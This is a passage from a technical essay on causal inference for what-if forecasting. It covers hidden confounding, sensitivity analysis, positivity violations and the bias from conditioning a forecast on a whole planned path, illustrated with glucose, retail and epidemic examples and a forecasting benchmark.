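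A network trained for accuracy may ignore a confounder, because the confounder may add little accuracy once the planned covariate is in the model. Suppose a shop sells 20 more tubs on hot days than on cool ones, and discounts have no effect. The shop offers discounts on 95% of hot days and 5% of cool days. Half of all days are hot, and other influences on sales have a standard deviation of 30 tubs. A model that uses both temperature and discounts has a mean squared error of 900 and estimates that discounts have no effect. A model that uses only discounts has an error of 919 and estimates that a discount sells 18 extra tubs. A penalty on complexity can easily remove an input that reduces the error by only 2%, even though the answer to the what-if question depends on it.

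Mechanistic models need the same care. Zhang and Crawford (2025), in *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations*, describe how researchers evaluate lockdowns and mask mandates by fitting a dynamic model of infection and rerunning it under another policy. This is in theory a special case of the g-formula, but they write that researchers rarely discuss whether the model's variables include enough of the time-varying confounders.

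The glucose model receives each participant's identity, which had the largest weight among the fixed traits (0.47). The model can therefore account for some unrecorded, stable differences between people, such as fitness or a regular prescription. Identity does not help it account for a single insulin injection or an unplanned nap.

### Intervening on a sensor reading

Isaac and colleagues also defend ignorability by arguing that intervening directly on heart rate and breathing, rather than on unobserved upstream causes such as fitness and hormones, leaves less room for hidden confounding.

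An invented example tests the claim. People exercise in half of all hours. Exercise adds 20 beats per minute to heart rate, which also has random variation with a standard deviation of 10, and it changes glucose by −8 mg/dL. Heart rate itself does nothing to glucose, and nobody records exercise. The slope of a regression of glucose on heart rate is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{heart rate}, \text{glucose})}{\text{Var}(\text{heart rate})} = \frac{20 \times (-8) \times 0.25}{20^2 \times 0.25 + 10^2} = \frac{-40}{200} = -0.2$$

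per beat per minute. A user who enters a heart rate 25 beats higher gets a forecast 5 mg/dL lower, although the true effect is zero. A more flexible model doesn't help. It would learn that a high heart rate makes exercise nearly certain, and for a rise of 25 beats from the average it would forecast a fall of 3.9. Bai's simulations caught pretrained forecasters making this kind of error.

The numbers in the example were chosen so that the −5 would match Isaac and colleagues' result for heart rate. The example shows that a record with no heart rate effect can produce such a result.

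Planning heart rate instead of exercise adds a source of confounding. If the plan sets exercise, exercise is the treatment, and only its own causes can confound it. If the plan sets heart rate, exercise becomes a common cause of the planned covariate and the outcome. Anything that confounded exercise still confounds heart rate, because it affects heart rate through exercise. Even a trial that randomized exercise would leave heart rate confounded, because exercise would still affect both heart rate and the outcome.

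Moving the intervention downstream is safe when the upstream cause affects the outcome only through the covariate. For example, hospitals may give different doses because their software has different default settings. If the setting affects patients only through the dose, nobody needs to record it. This doesn't hold for exercise, fear and fever, which also affect glucose by other routes.

The missing insulin and meal records are a further problem. Digesting a meal raises both heart rate and glucose. The meal flag depends on a rise in glucose that begins some time after the first bite, so the history at the forecast date may contain no sign of a meal eaten five minutes earlier. Isaac and colleagues found larger errors for participants on insulin and suspect that the missing injection times are the reason, which supports the view that insulin matters for glucose. Insulin is a confounder if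 it also changes heart rate, for instance when an injection causes low glucose, which speeds up the heart. Isaac and colleagues cite a long history of sensor readings as a safeguard. Those readings give partial information about insulin, because past glucose reflects past insulin, but they give none about an injection that has not yet taken effect.

### Randomisation and negative controls

No analysis of the record alone can confirm sequential ignorability, but outside evidence can make it more or less credible. The best evidence is a record of randomised decisions. In a **micro-randomised trial**, a program randomises a decision many times for each participant, such as whether their phone suggests a walk. The probabilities may depend on the history, so the program could suggest walks more often after high readings. Sequential ignorability then holds by design, but baseline ignorability fails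 because of the feedback the program creates. The guarantee covers the suggestions but not the walks, because participants still decide whether to walk, and their heart rate also depends on other things.

Most businesses could randomise a few of their decisions. A retail chain, for example, can choose promotion days at random in a few shops and compare the measured gain with its forecaster's what-if forecast.

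A **negative control** is an outcome that the covariate cannot affect but that shares the covariate's suspected hidden causes. For example, a discount on ice cream should not change sales of sunscreen. If a model finds that it does, after adjusting for the history, hot weather is probably biasing the estimates for both products. Finding no effect on sunscreen is weaker evidence that the ice cream estimate is unbiased, because sunscreen shares only some of the hidden causes of ice cream sales. Feedback also makes some outcomes unsuitable as controls. Heart rate at three o'clock cannot affect glucose at two, but glucose at two may well affect heart rate at three, so an association between them is not evidence of a hidden cause.

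### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from the assumption that ignorability fails and asks by how much it would have to fail to change the conclusion. The **E-value**, which VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded covariates, to explain away an estimated effect. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 it is

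$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)},$$

and for a protective treatment we first take the reciprocal. In the exercise example, the second session lowers the risk of a high reading from 0.8 to 0.6 after a high first reading, which gives $RR = 1.33$ and $E = 2.0$. After a normal first reading it lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, so $RR = 3$ and $E = 5.4$. The two estimated effects are the same size in percentage points, but a much weaker hidden cause could account for the first. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments that change over time and computes it for each period, to find the periods that are most vulnerable.

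Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 marginal sensitivity model gives a range instead of a single threshold. It assumes that knowing the hidden cause would change the odds of treatment, given the history, by at most a factor of $\Lambda$, so ignorability holds if $\Lambda = 1$.

Take $\Lambda = 2$ for the second session. After a high first reading, 80% of people exercise, and 60% of them have a high second reading. Under ignorability, 60% of the other people would also have had one if they had exercised. With $\Lambda = 2$, their share of high readings and their share of normal readings may each differ from the exercisers' by up to a factor of 2, so the 60% could be anything from 30% to 80%. If everyone exercised, the risk would therefore lie between $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54$ and $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The same calculation for the other cases gives these ranges:

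| Effect on the risk of a high second reading | Estimate | Range at $\Lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second session, after a high first reading | −0.20 | −0.34 to 0 |
| Second session, after a normal first reading | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.09 |
| Always exercise, compared with never | −0.30 | −0.42 to −0.14 |

The last row assumes that a coin flip still decides the first session. If a hidden cause can act at every step, the errors multiply. With $\Lambda = 1.2$ at each of the twelve five-minute steps in an hour, the weight of a case that followed the plan could be wrong by a factor of up to $1.2^{12} \approx 8.9$.

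Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, derives bounds of this kind for several periods from observed data alone. His main model restricts only how a hidden cause relates to the potential outcomes, and two others also cover the covariates under the plan. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) applies the 2006 model to interventions that shift the odds of treatment instead of fixing it. It shows that the observed data determine the sharpest possible bounds but describes technical obstacles to estimating them. Its bounds are for a treatment that is either given or not, so they do not apply directly to a price or a heart rate.

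### Comparing estimates with trials

When a trial exists, an analyst can check whether the g-formula gives the same answer from observational records as the trial did. START, a randomised trial of when to begin HIV treatment, followed 4,685 people for a mean of 3.0 years. In the group that began at once, 42 people (1.8%) had a serious illness or died, compared with 96 (4.1%) in the group that waited. The hazard ratio was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.62.

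Lodi, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Estimates in Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, compare START with observational data on the same choice from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration. They first give both studies the same protocol, including the eligibility criteria, treatment strategies and end of follow-up. They then analyse both in the same way, and finally run sensitivity analyses on the differences they could not remove.

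Without these steps, a comparison can mislead. Half the people in START had a CD4 count above 651 when they joined, while the mean among Dickerman and colleagues' veterans was 223. The outcome in START was any serious illness or death, but in the veterans' study it was death within five years. If the two estimates differed, there would be several possible explanations besides hidden confounding, and if they agreed, it might be by chance.

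Matching an observational study's protocol to a trial's does not remove confounding. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer* notes this about its own comparison with a trial, since doctors in routine practice still chose the treatments. Agreement between the two results is therefore evidence about confounding, but only for the treatment, outcome and population that the trial covered. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* describes a common next step, in which researchers reproduce a trial and then apply the same design to people whom trials often leave out, such as pregnant women or older adults. This assumes that the recorded covariates are also sufficient to control confounding in the new group. The assumption may fail for frail patients whom the trial left out if doctors treat them based on impressions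 that they never record.

### Testing a forecast under a plan

A forecaster can have low error on recorded series and still give wrong what-if forecasts. Consider a second world where heart rate does affect glucose, but the distribution of glucose at each heart rate is the same as in the hidden-exercise example. The recorded data look identical in both worlds, so any forecaster has the same error in both. But raising heart rate by 25 beats from the average lowers glucose by 3.9 mg/dL in the second world and has no effect on it in the first. In the hidden-exercise world, using heart rate even improves accuracy, although it is misleading for what-if forecasts, because a linear model that uses it removes half of the variance in glucose that exercise causes.

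A fairer test would compare the forecast with what happens when people follow the plan. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) reports that a review of 13 studies making such predictions found none that tested their performance. Checking the forecast only against people who happened to follow the plan can be misleading. In the exercise example, 190 of 1,000 people exercised both times and 79 of them (42%) had a high second reading, so a correct forecast of 25% would look much too low.

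Keogh and van Geloven instead drop each person's data from the moment that person departs from the plan and weight the remaining data by inverse probability. This method gave the correct 25% in the earlier exercise example. They then compute the usual measures on the weighted data, such as how closely predicted risks match observed ones and how well the model ranks people by risk. In simulations where the causal assumptions held, their estimates agreed with those from ideal datasets in which everybody had followed the plan. Under the strategy of never treating, a correct model looked badly calibrated when it was tested only on the people who followed the plan.

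They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The model predicted an average three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health, of 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratios of observed to predicted risk were 0.983 and 1.060, respectively. The model ranked people fairly well under the plan of no transplant, where the probability that it gave the higher risk to the person who had the event first was 0.749. Under the plan of a transplant, this probability was 0.561, little better than chance (0.5). The model would therefore be more useful in allocating donated livers for identifying who is at high risk without a transplant than for predicting who would benefit from the best outcomes after one.

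The weights need the same three assumptions as the g-formula, and the test data must include the confounders as well as the model's inputs. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated the assumptions, their estimates became biased, but were still less biased than the simple test in 58 of 64 comparisons. A hidden common cause can make the method fail completely. In the hidden-exercise example, the record contains only heart rate and glucose, so everyone with the same heart rate gets the same weight. The weighted average glucose at 25 beats above normal is then the recorded average, so a forecaster that has learned the association between heart rate and glucose passes the test.

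## Positivity and plans the data never contain

Positivity, the last of the g-formula's three assumptions, rules out cases where nobody with a given history ever followed the plan. Recording every confounder does not help in those cases.

### Which histories matter

The condition has to hold at every step, but only for histories that can arise under the plan.

Suppose 10% of the people who exercise at step 1 have a reading so low that their doctor forbids exercise at step 2, and nobody has such a reading without exercising. The plan to exercise at both steps violates positivity, because the record contains nobody who exercised after a very low reading. The plan to exercise only at step 1 satisfies it, because people with very low readings rest at step 2, as the plan requires. The plan to exercise only at step 2 also satisfies it, because nobody who follows it has a very low reading before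 step 2.

Frauen and colleagues require every treatment to be possible after every history that occurs. This version of positivity is easier to state but stricter than necessary, and the plan to exercise only at step 2 would fail it.

In their glucose study, Isaac and colleagues require only that the whole planned path have a positive probability given the history at the forecast date. This condition is too weak when there is feedback. In the example, exercising twice has a positive probability because people do it after ordinary readings, but the data contain no second session for the 10%. The whole-path condition is enough only if baseline ignorability also holds.

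Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, distinguish two ways positivity can fail. In a **structural violation**, the plan is impossible for some people, as with the doctor's ban. In a **practical violation**, the plan is possible but too rare to appear in the data. Their example is efavirenz, an HIV drug whose concentration in the blood depends on how fast the body breaks it down. Children who break it down slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations even on a reduced dose, and children who break it down fast rarely reach high ones.

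More data of the same kind can fix a practical positivity violation but not a structural one. You often can't tell from the record which kind you have. If a shop has never charged 3 euros for ice cream, head office may forbid that price, or nobody may have thought of it.

### How support shrinks with the horizon

The glucose record contains about two million five-minute readings, which make about 167,000 non-overlapping hour-long windows. If the planned value has probability 0.5 at each of the 12 steps, the whole path has probability $0.5^{12} = 0.00024$, so about 40 windows are expected to contain it. If the probability is 0.3 per step, the expected number is 0.09.

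Real covariates persist, which makes some plans more common in the data and others rarer. Suppose heart rate is either high or normal, is high 5% of the time, and after a high reading is high again five minutes later with probability 0.9. A full hour of high readings then has probability $0.05 \times 0.9^{11} = 0.016$, so the record should contain about 2,600 such windows. A plan that alternates between high and normal every five minutes has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, even though both plans use only values that are common in the record.

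Even 2,600 windows are few once the history matters, because they come from different people at different times of day, with different glucose readings beforehand. *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies* (2025) notes that the identification assumptions impose more restrictions for later outcomes. The record may therefore support a forecast for the next step but not for the twelfth.

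Inverse probability weights grow just as fast. If the probability of following the plan is 0.5 at each step, a case that follows it for the whole hour gets a weight of 4,096. Neural networks that use products of inverse probabilities have the same instability.

One way to measure support for a whole plan is to multiply the estimated probabilities of following it at each step, given the history. *Using Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Complex Settings with Dynamic Interventions* (2018) recommends reporting these cumulative probabilities for each treatment rule. In its simulations, the rules with very small cumulative probabilities performed worst.

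### Continuous covariates

Any exact path of a continuous covariate has probability zero, so positivity is a condition on the density, whose size depends on the units. A density of 0.02 per beat per minute equals 1.2 per beat per second, so a rule such as "a density below 0.001 is too low" means different things in studies that use different units.

Bao and Schomaker avoid this by finding, for each person, the most likely values that together contain 95% of the probability given that person's covariates. Values outside this set count as unsupported. Their **non-overlap ratio** for a planned value is the share of people for whom it is unsupported.

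Suppose heart rate at the next step is normally distributed, with mean 75 beats per minute and standard deviation 10 for people who are sitting, and mean 105 and standard deviation 12 for people who are walking. Heart rates within two standard deviations of the mean run from 55 to 95 for sitters and from 81 to 129 for walkers. If 90% of people are sitting, the non-overlap ratio at 107 is 0.9.

Even with a positive density, few or no cases match the plan exactly, so any estimate has to rely on cases that come close and on the assumption that the outcome changes smoothly between them. Suppose heart rate is within 5 beats of the plan with probability 0.6 at each step, and within 10 beats with probability 0.8. Over an hour, about 360 windows stay within 5 beats and about 11,000 within 10. The wider band contains about 30 times as many cases, but they include hours at 97 and hours at 117.

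### The check in SSM-CGM

Isaac and colleagues checked positivity by plotting the distributions of heart rate and breathing rate at each time of day. They found that the planned values occurred throughout the day and that raised levels lasting 30 to 60 minutes were plausible. They also limited each plan to the hours when its values were common and excluded implausible cases, such as a very high heart rate during sleep. They concluded that their plans satisfy positivity.

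Limiting the plans to those hours was sensible, but the check conditions on the time of day instead of the history, which the paper's own condition requires. Suppose that at 3 p.m. 10% of people are moving, and that 70% of them keep a heart rate near 107 for the next hour, compared with 1% of the others. Given only the time, the probability of keeping that heart rate is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.079$. For someone who has been sitting at a desk, it is 0.01, and for someone who takes a drug that slows the heart, it may be close to zero. The average over all histories can be well above zero even when many of the histories have no support.

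The plots also pool data across people, whereas the model receives each person's identity. If heart rate were normally distributed, about 2% of a person's readings would exceed the planned level of two standard deviations, or about five hours of a ten-day recording. Most of that time probably comes in spells shorter than an hour, so many people may never have had a full hour like the planned one. Forecasts for them depend on what the model learned from other people.

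Spells of 30 to 60 minutes give some evidence about heart rate paths, but the plan holds heart rate at one value for the full 60 minutes. Positivity also has to hold for heart rate together with the inputs that stay as recorded. For someone who sat still, the plan requires an hour at 107 beats per minute with no steps, and the distribution of heart rate alone cannot show whether such an hour ever occurred.

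A stricter check would estimate the joint distribution of the planned inputs given each person's history, then compute how much of its probability lies near the plan. A simpler check would count the recorded hours with a similar history and similar inputs throughout.

### Forecasts without data behind them

When no case in the data followed the plan, a weighted estimate does not exist, so the analyst notices the problem. A neural forecaster still returns a forecast, because it accepts any numbers as input.

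Suppose a shop sold 100 tubs a day at 5 euros and 120 at 4 euros, and never charged anything else. A straight line through these points forecasts 160 tubs at 2 euros. A decision tree, which predicts an average of recorded outcomes, forecasts 120. If the freezer holds 130 tubs, the true answer might be 130. All three answers fit the record equally well, so the choice among them depends on the type of model and not on the data.

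The forecaster's prediction interval has the same weakness. The forecaster was trained on no outcomes at 2 euros, so its interval there can be narrow without data to justify it.

Bao and Schomaker measured the effect of such extrapolation in simulations with 1,000 people each. When the outcome was a linear function of the dose, estimates stayed accurate even at doses that few people could have received. When the function was logarithmic or sinusoidal, errors grew at those doses. An analyst without data at a dose cannot tell which of these cases applies.

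### WhatIf-Bench

In WhatIf-Bench (October 2026), a benchmark designed to have no confounding, Ashok and colleagues measured how forecasters perform outside the recorded range. They took 100 target series from the benchmark's four simulators (22 from the data centre, 11 from the power grid, 30 from road traffic and 37 from the water network) and added the effects of the covariates by formula. For example, a computer's utilisation halves when its number of processor cores doubles.

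They had first tried to intervene in the simulators themselves, but the results were unreliable outside the range for which the simulators were calibrated. Some power grid runs failed outright, and interventions in the data centre often pushed it into a new regime. A detailed model of a system can therefore also fail when a plan goes outside the range the model was calibrated for.

In each task, the forecaster receives a history that starts with a quiet stretch, followed by 1 to 64 events. An event multiplies one to five covariates by random factors between 0.1 and 8 for 32 to 512 steps. The forecaster then receives the covariates for one more event and predicts the target. In a Replay task, this event repeats the covariate values of a past one. In a Novel task, it moves each covariate outside its range in the history. If the largest factor so far was 8, the new one is between 13 and 20.

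Ashok and colleagues generated 40,000 tasks and kept the 37,665 in which every event moved the target by at least 10%. Because the factors are random and do not respond to the target, there are no hidden common causes and no feedback. The formulas also ensure that consistency holds. The drop in performance from Replay to Novel therefore measures how much worse the forecasts get outside the recorded range.

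The score, called skill, is the relative reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last value, so 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than repeating. Ashok and colleagues tested two language models, seven pretrained forecasters and three regression models. The table shows a selection, and the figures marked "about" are derived from other reported scores.

| Model | Type | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
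|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | language model | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| t0-gamma | pretrained forecaster | 64.5% | 77.3% | about 44% |
| TimesFM-3 | pretrained forecaster | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% |
| TS-ICL | pretrained forecaster | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | regression (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
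| Linear regression | regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model lost skill on Novel tasks. Good Replay scores did not guarantee good Novel ones. For example, TS-ICL beat t0-gamma on Replay but trailed it by about 20 points on Novel. XGBoost lost most of its skill, as expected, because decision trees cannot forecast a level absent from their training data.

Ashok and colleagues replaced the variable names with labels such as "covariate 1", so the language models' lead does not come from knowing about data centres or traffic. The main score somewhat understates that lead, because the language models gave only a median forecast, while the pretrained forecasters gave nine quantiles, which helps on that score. On median forecasts alone, t0-gamma's skill was 58.4% and Claude's was still 72.5%.

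Novel tasks were much harder when several covariates changed together. With one covariate, both language models reached 75%. With five, Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%, and TS-ICL fell to −12%. On Replay tasks, the number of covariates made little difference. A user who sets price, advertising and opening hours all to new values can therefore expect a worse forecast than one who sets only the price to a new value.

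Models did better on Novel tasks when the history contained more events. From the fewest events to the most, skill rose from 24% to 58% for Claude, from 19% to 42% for Gemini and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2. Most models gained little on Replay tasks, because one past event can be enough to predict a repeat of it.

Some Novel tasks may be impossible to do well. The time a computer spends active grows linearly with its number of cores, reaching 3.8 times its usual value when the cores are multiplied by 8 and 5.8 times when they are multiplied by 13. One formula for traffic delay is exponential, and adds about 13,000 to the delay when its input is multiplied by 8 and about 3.2 million when it is multiplied by 13. A forecaster that has seen only increases of up to eightfold has little basis for predicting the 3.2 million.

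In other ways the benchmark is easier than real planning. Each covariate always moves the target in the same direction within the factors used, every covariate matters, and the added effects contain no noise. The benchmark also doesn't test plans that fall in gaps in the record, such as a price of 4.50 euros when the shop has charged only 4 and 5, or a price and an advertising budget that have each occurred but never together.

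### Changing the plan

*Regression and Causality* (2020) concludes that little can be done about severe positivity violations except to change the question or the population. Most remedies change one or the other.

**Shift interventions** stay close to what people already do. Under the policies that Díaz and colleagues study, positivity requires only that if a value can occur after some history, the shifted value can too. Suppose a person's history allows heart rates from 60 to 90. A fixed plan of 107 has no support, but a shift of +10 does if the policy leaves values above 80 unchanged. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) recommends such policies partly because they make positivity more plausible than fixed plans do.

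With the shift, we estimate the effect of a smaller change. If all values from 60 to 90 are equally likely, the policy raises heart rate by 6.7 beats on average, not 10. Shifts over several steps also need a stronger form of ignorability. In the earlier exercise example, the unrecorded training schedule was harmless under a fixed plan. Under a shift, the second session depends on what the person would naturally have done, so the schedule must be recorded.

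Díaz and colleagues also define a **stochastic** version that avoids this extra requirement. It draws each person's value at random from the shifted distribution for people with the same history, instead of shifting that person's own value. This version suits a campaign that encourages a population to exercise more, but it does not describe what happens when a particular person adds ten minutes to a planned session.

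**Incremental interventions** change the odds of a yes-or-no treatment. If the probability of treatment given the history is $g$, an intervention that multiplies the odds by $\delta$ makes it

$$\frac{\delta g}{\delta g + 1 - g}.$$

Multiplying the odds leaves $g$ unchanged where it is 0 or 1, so this approach needs no positivity assumption. In the earlier example of two exercise sessions, doubling the odds raises the probability of a second session from 0.8 to 0.89 after a high first reading and from 0.2 to 0.33 after a normal one. Doubling the odds of the first session too lowers the risk of a high second reading from 0.412 to 0.376. This estimates the effect of encouraging exercise. It doesn't give the risk for a person who wants to exercise both times, which would be 0.25.

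**Feasible plans** keep the planned value for everyone who could have it and give everyone else the nearest supported value. Bao and Schomaker applied this to a trial in Zambia and Uganda, using complete data on 83 children who took efavirenz. Concentrations between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L had support for nearly all the children. The feasible and standard curves were similar in that range and diverged at the extremes. In the simulations with logarithmic and sinusoidal outcomes, the feasible curve had smaller errors than the standard one.

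The drawback is that the horizontal axis now shows the concentration doctors aim for instead of the concentration children actually have. At a target of 6 mg/L, the curve may describe many children whose concentrations are much lower. If the curve flattens there, the cause may be the reassignment rather than the drug.

*Causal Inference with Continuous (Multiple Time Point) Interventions* (Schomaker, 2026) describes CICI, an R package that extends the method to plans over several steps. For each step, CICI reports the average feasible value and the percentage of cases for which the planned value was infeasible. Because it finds feasible values separately for each step, together they may still form a sequence that nobody followed.

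An analyst can also **trim** the population, keeping only the people for whom the planned value has support. But the group then changes with the plan, so a comparison of two plans may involve different people. In Bao and Schomaker's simulations, the trimmed estimates were often unstable.

*Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) answers the original question without assuming positivity. It estimates the slope of the curve at each dose from people who received about that dose, then adds up the slopes. This assumes instead that the slope among those people also holds for everyone else. That assumption would fail for a drug whose effect differs between fast and slow metabolisers, if each group mostly has its own range of concentrations.

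### Checking support and declining to answer

A diagnostic shows where the answer depends on extrapolation without changing the plan. The non-overlap ratio does this for continuous covariates. For treatments with a few categories, *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) uses regression trees to split the data into subgroups and find those in which a treatment is rare or absent. The trees can find combinations of covariates that an analyst would not think to check. A very small subgroup may have little effect on a population average but still matters a great deal for a forecast about someone in it.

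Diagnostics themselves require estimates and thresholds. In the efavirenz study, the share of unsupported children depended on whether the range covered 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability. Checking paths is harder, and *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025), which also studies efavirenz, simplifies one analysis by assuming that each child's concentration was the same at weeks 6 and 36.

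A forecaster could decline to answer when support is missing. Ashok and colleagues argue that a capable system should recognise when the history is not enough to answer a query and should say so, but they leave tests of this ability to future work. Their main score rewards caution somewhat, because a forecaster that widens its intervals when evidence is weak is penalised less than an overconfident one.

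Refusing to forecast an untried plan has a drawback too, since planners often ask about a new price because nobody has tried it. An experiment can supply the missing data, but its design matters for long plans. If a chain flips a coin for each shop every week to choose between 3 and 5 euros, about one shop in 4,096 will charge 3 euros for all 12 weeks. If it flips one coin per shop and keeps that price throughout, about half the shops will charge 3 euros for all 12 weeks.

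## Conditioning on the whole plan compared with the g-formula

If consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity hold, the g-formula gives the outcome under a plan. A forecaster with known-future covariates instead conditions on the whole planned path at once and returns the distribution of outcomes among recorded cases that followed that path. The two answers agree if nothing that happens during the horizon influences the rest of the path. If people change the path in response to events along the way, the answers usually differ, however much data the forecaster is trained on.

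### The extra condition

The chain rule of probability splits the direct forecast into one factor per step. With $V_s$ again standing for all the variables at step $s$ that the plan does not set,

$$p(v_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t, A_{t+1:t+h} = a) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{t+h} p(v_s \mid H_{s-1},\; A_{s:t+h} = a_{s:t+h}).$$

The g-formula is the product

$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{t+h} p(v_s \mid H_{s-1},\; A_s = a_s).$$

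Direct conditioning differs from the g-formula only in that its factor for step $s$ also conditions on the plan's entries after step $s$. For a shop that plans a month of prices, the g-formula predicts the first Monday's sales from that Monday's price, while direct conditioning predicts them from the prices of all four weeks.

To see how much this matters, write the probability of recording both the path $a$ and the outcomes $v$ as the product of $p(a_s \mid H_{s-1})\,p(v_s \mid H_{s-1}, a_s)$ over the steps, and divide by the probability of the path:

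$$p(v \mid H_t, a) = \underbrace{\prod_s p(v_s \mid H_{s-1}, a_s)}_{\text{g-formula}} \;\times\; \frac{\prod_s p(a_s \mid H_{s-1})}{p(a \mid H_t)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of following the plan when the outcomes along the way are $v$. The denominator is the average of that probability over all the outcomes that can arise under the plan. Direct conditioning therefore overweights outcomes that make people carry on with the plan and underweights outcomes that make them abandon it.

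The two distributions are equal exactly when the fraction is 1 for every $v$ that can arise under the plan. Baseline ignorability, under which the whole path is independent of the potential outcomes given the history at the forecast date, guarantees this:

$$p(V(a) = v \mid H_t) = p(V(a) = v \mid H_t, A_{t+1:t+h} = a) = p(V = v \mid H_t, A_{t+1:t+h} = a).$$

The first equality follows from baseline ignorability and the second from consistency. The g-formula computes the distribution on the left-hand side, because baseline ignorability implies the sequential condition. The right-hand side is the direct forecast.

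The outcome forecast can be correct even when the fraction differs from 1. Suppose a shop cuts its prices whenever the local football team wins, and the team's results otherwise have no bearing on sales. The fraction differs from 1 because a path with many price cuts implies many wins, but the sales forecast is still correct. The error arises when people react to something that also helps predict later outcomes.

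A forecast for one step ahead has no later plan entries, so the two methods always agree. Frauen and colleagues call direct conditioning "history adjustment" and prove that for longer plans its estimation error does not go to zero even with unlimited data, while a chain of regressions or inverse probability weighting converges on the right answer. They still include direct conditioning among their methods because its estimates vary little from sample to sample, which can outweigh the bias when data are scarce.

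### The exercise example again

In the earlier example, a coin flip decides whether each person exercises in the first session, and people exercise in the second with probability 0.8 after a high first reading and 0.2 after a normal one. The g-formula gave a risk of a high second reading of 0.25 if everyone exercises in both sessions and 0.55 if no one exercises in either.

After one session, 30% of people have a high first reading, so the probability of a second session is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The probability of a second session and a high second reading is $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.158$. Direct conditioning therefore gives a forecast of $0.158 / 0.38 = 0.416$ for always exercising. The same calculation for never exercising gives $0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40$. The estimated effect of always rather than never exercising is then +0.016, while the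 true effect is −0.30.

The first reading is the cause. Among everyone who exercises at step 1, 30% have a high reading. Among those who go on to exercise again, $0.24 / 0.38 = 63\%$ had one, because people are more likely to exercise again after a high reading. The forecast for the second reading therefore starts from a group with many more high first readings than there would be if everyone followed the plan.

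| Plan | High first reading, g-formula | High first reading, direct | High second reading, g-formula | High second reading, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise at both steps | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Exercise at step 1 only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Exercise at step 2 only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Never exercise | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The direct forecasts also rank the plans in the wrong order. The best plan is to exercise twice, but the direct forecasts rank exercising only at step 1 first. They rank exercising only at step 2 last, though it is the second best plan.

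The direct numbers are all correct for the recorded data. In a backtest on the people who exercised twice, a forecast of 0.42 has a mean squared error of 0.243, while the correct what-if answer of 0.25 has an error of 0.270. Training a model to reduce forecast error therefore moves it towards 0.42.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to their readings. If they exercised at step 2 with probability 0.55 after a high reading and 0.45 after a normal one, direct conditioning would give 0.27 for always exercising and 0.525 for never exercising. The resulting effect of about −0.25 is close enough to the true effect of −0.30 for many purposes.

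### Which way the error goes

Zhang and Crawford break the error down step by step, for epidemics and public health measures. At each step, the direct factor equals the g-formula's factor multiplied by

$$\frac{p(a_{s+1:t+h} \mid H_{s-1}, a_s, v_s)}{p(a_{s+1:t+h} \mid H_{s-1}, a_s)}.$$

This ratio is the probability of the rest of the plan once the outcome at step $s$ is known, divided by its probability before that outcome. In the exercise example, after a first session, the ratio is $0.8/0.38 = 2.1$ for a high first reading and $0.2/0.38 = 0.53$ for a normal one. Multiplying the true probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, by these ratios gives the distorted probabilities, 0.63 and 0.37.

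Zhang and Crawford use the ratio to find plans for which the error has a known sign. They call a plan **opportunistic** if the intermediate outcomes that make people more likely to follow the rest of it also lead to better final outcomes. For such a plan, they prove that direct conditioning underestimates the risk of the bad outcome. Never exercising is opportunistic, since people with normal first readings tend to skip the second session and also have lower risk later, so the direct forecast is 0.40 instead of 0.55. For always exercising, the direct forecast is too high because people with high readings tend to stay on the plan. The two errors have opposite signs, so subtracting one forecast from the other adds their sizes.

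Doing nothing in an epidemic is an opportunistic plan if more infections early on lead to more infections in the end and governments step in once infections pass a threshold. Both conditions are easy to meet. Zhang and Crawford simulated this with a population of one million, 200 people infected at the start, and a disease that each infected person initially passes to two others on average. The government introduced restrictions, which reduced contacts by about a fifth, when the total number of people infected so far passed a threshold that varied between 5% and 30% of the population.

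With no restrictions for 100 days, the epidemic infected more than 75% of the population on average. Among simulated epidemics in which restrictions never began, the average was at most 10%. An analyst who conditions on "no restrictions" sees only the epidemics that died out by chance and will conclude that restrictions are hardly necessary. The error was larger for lower thresholds.

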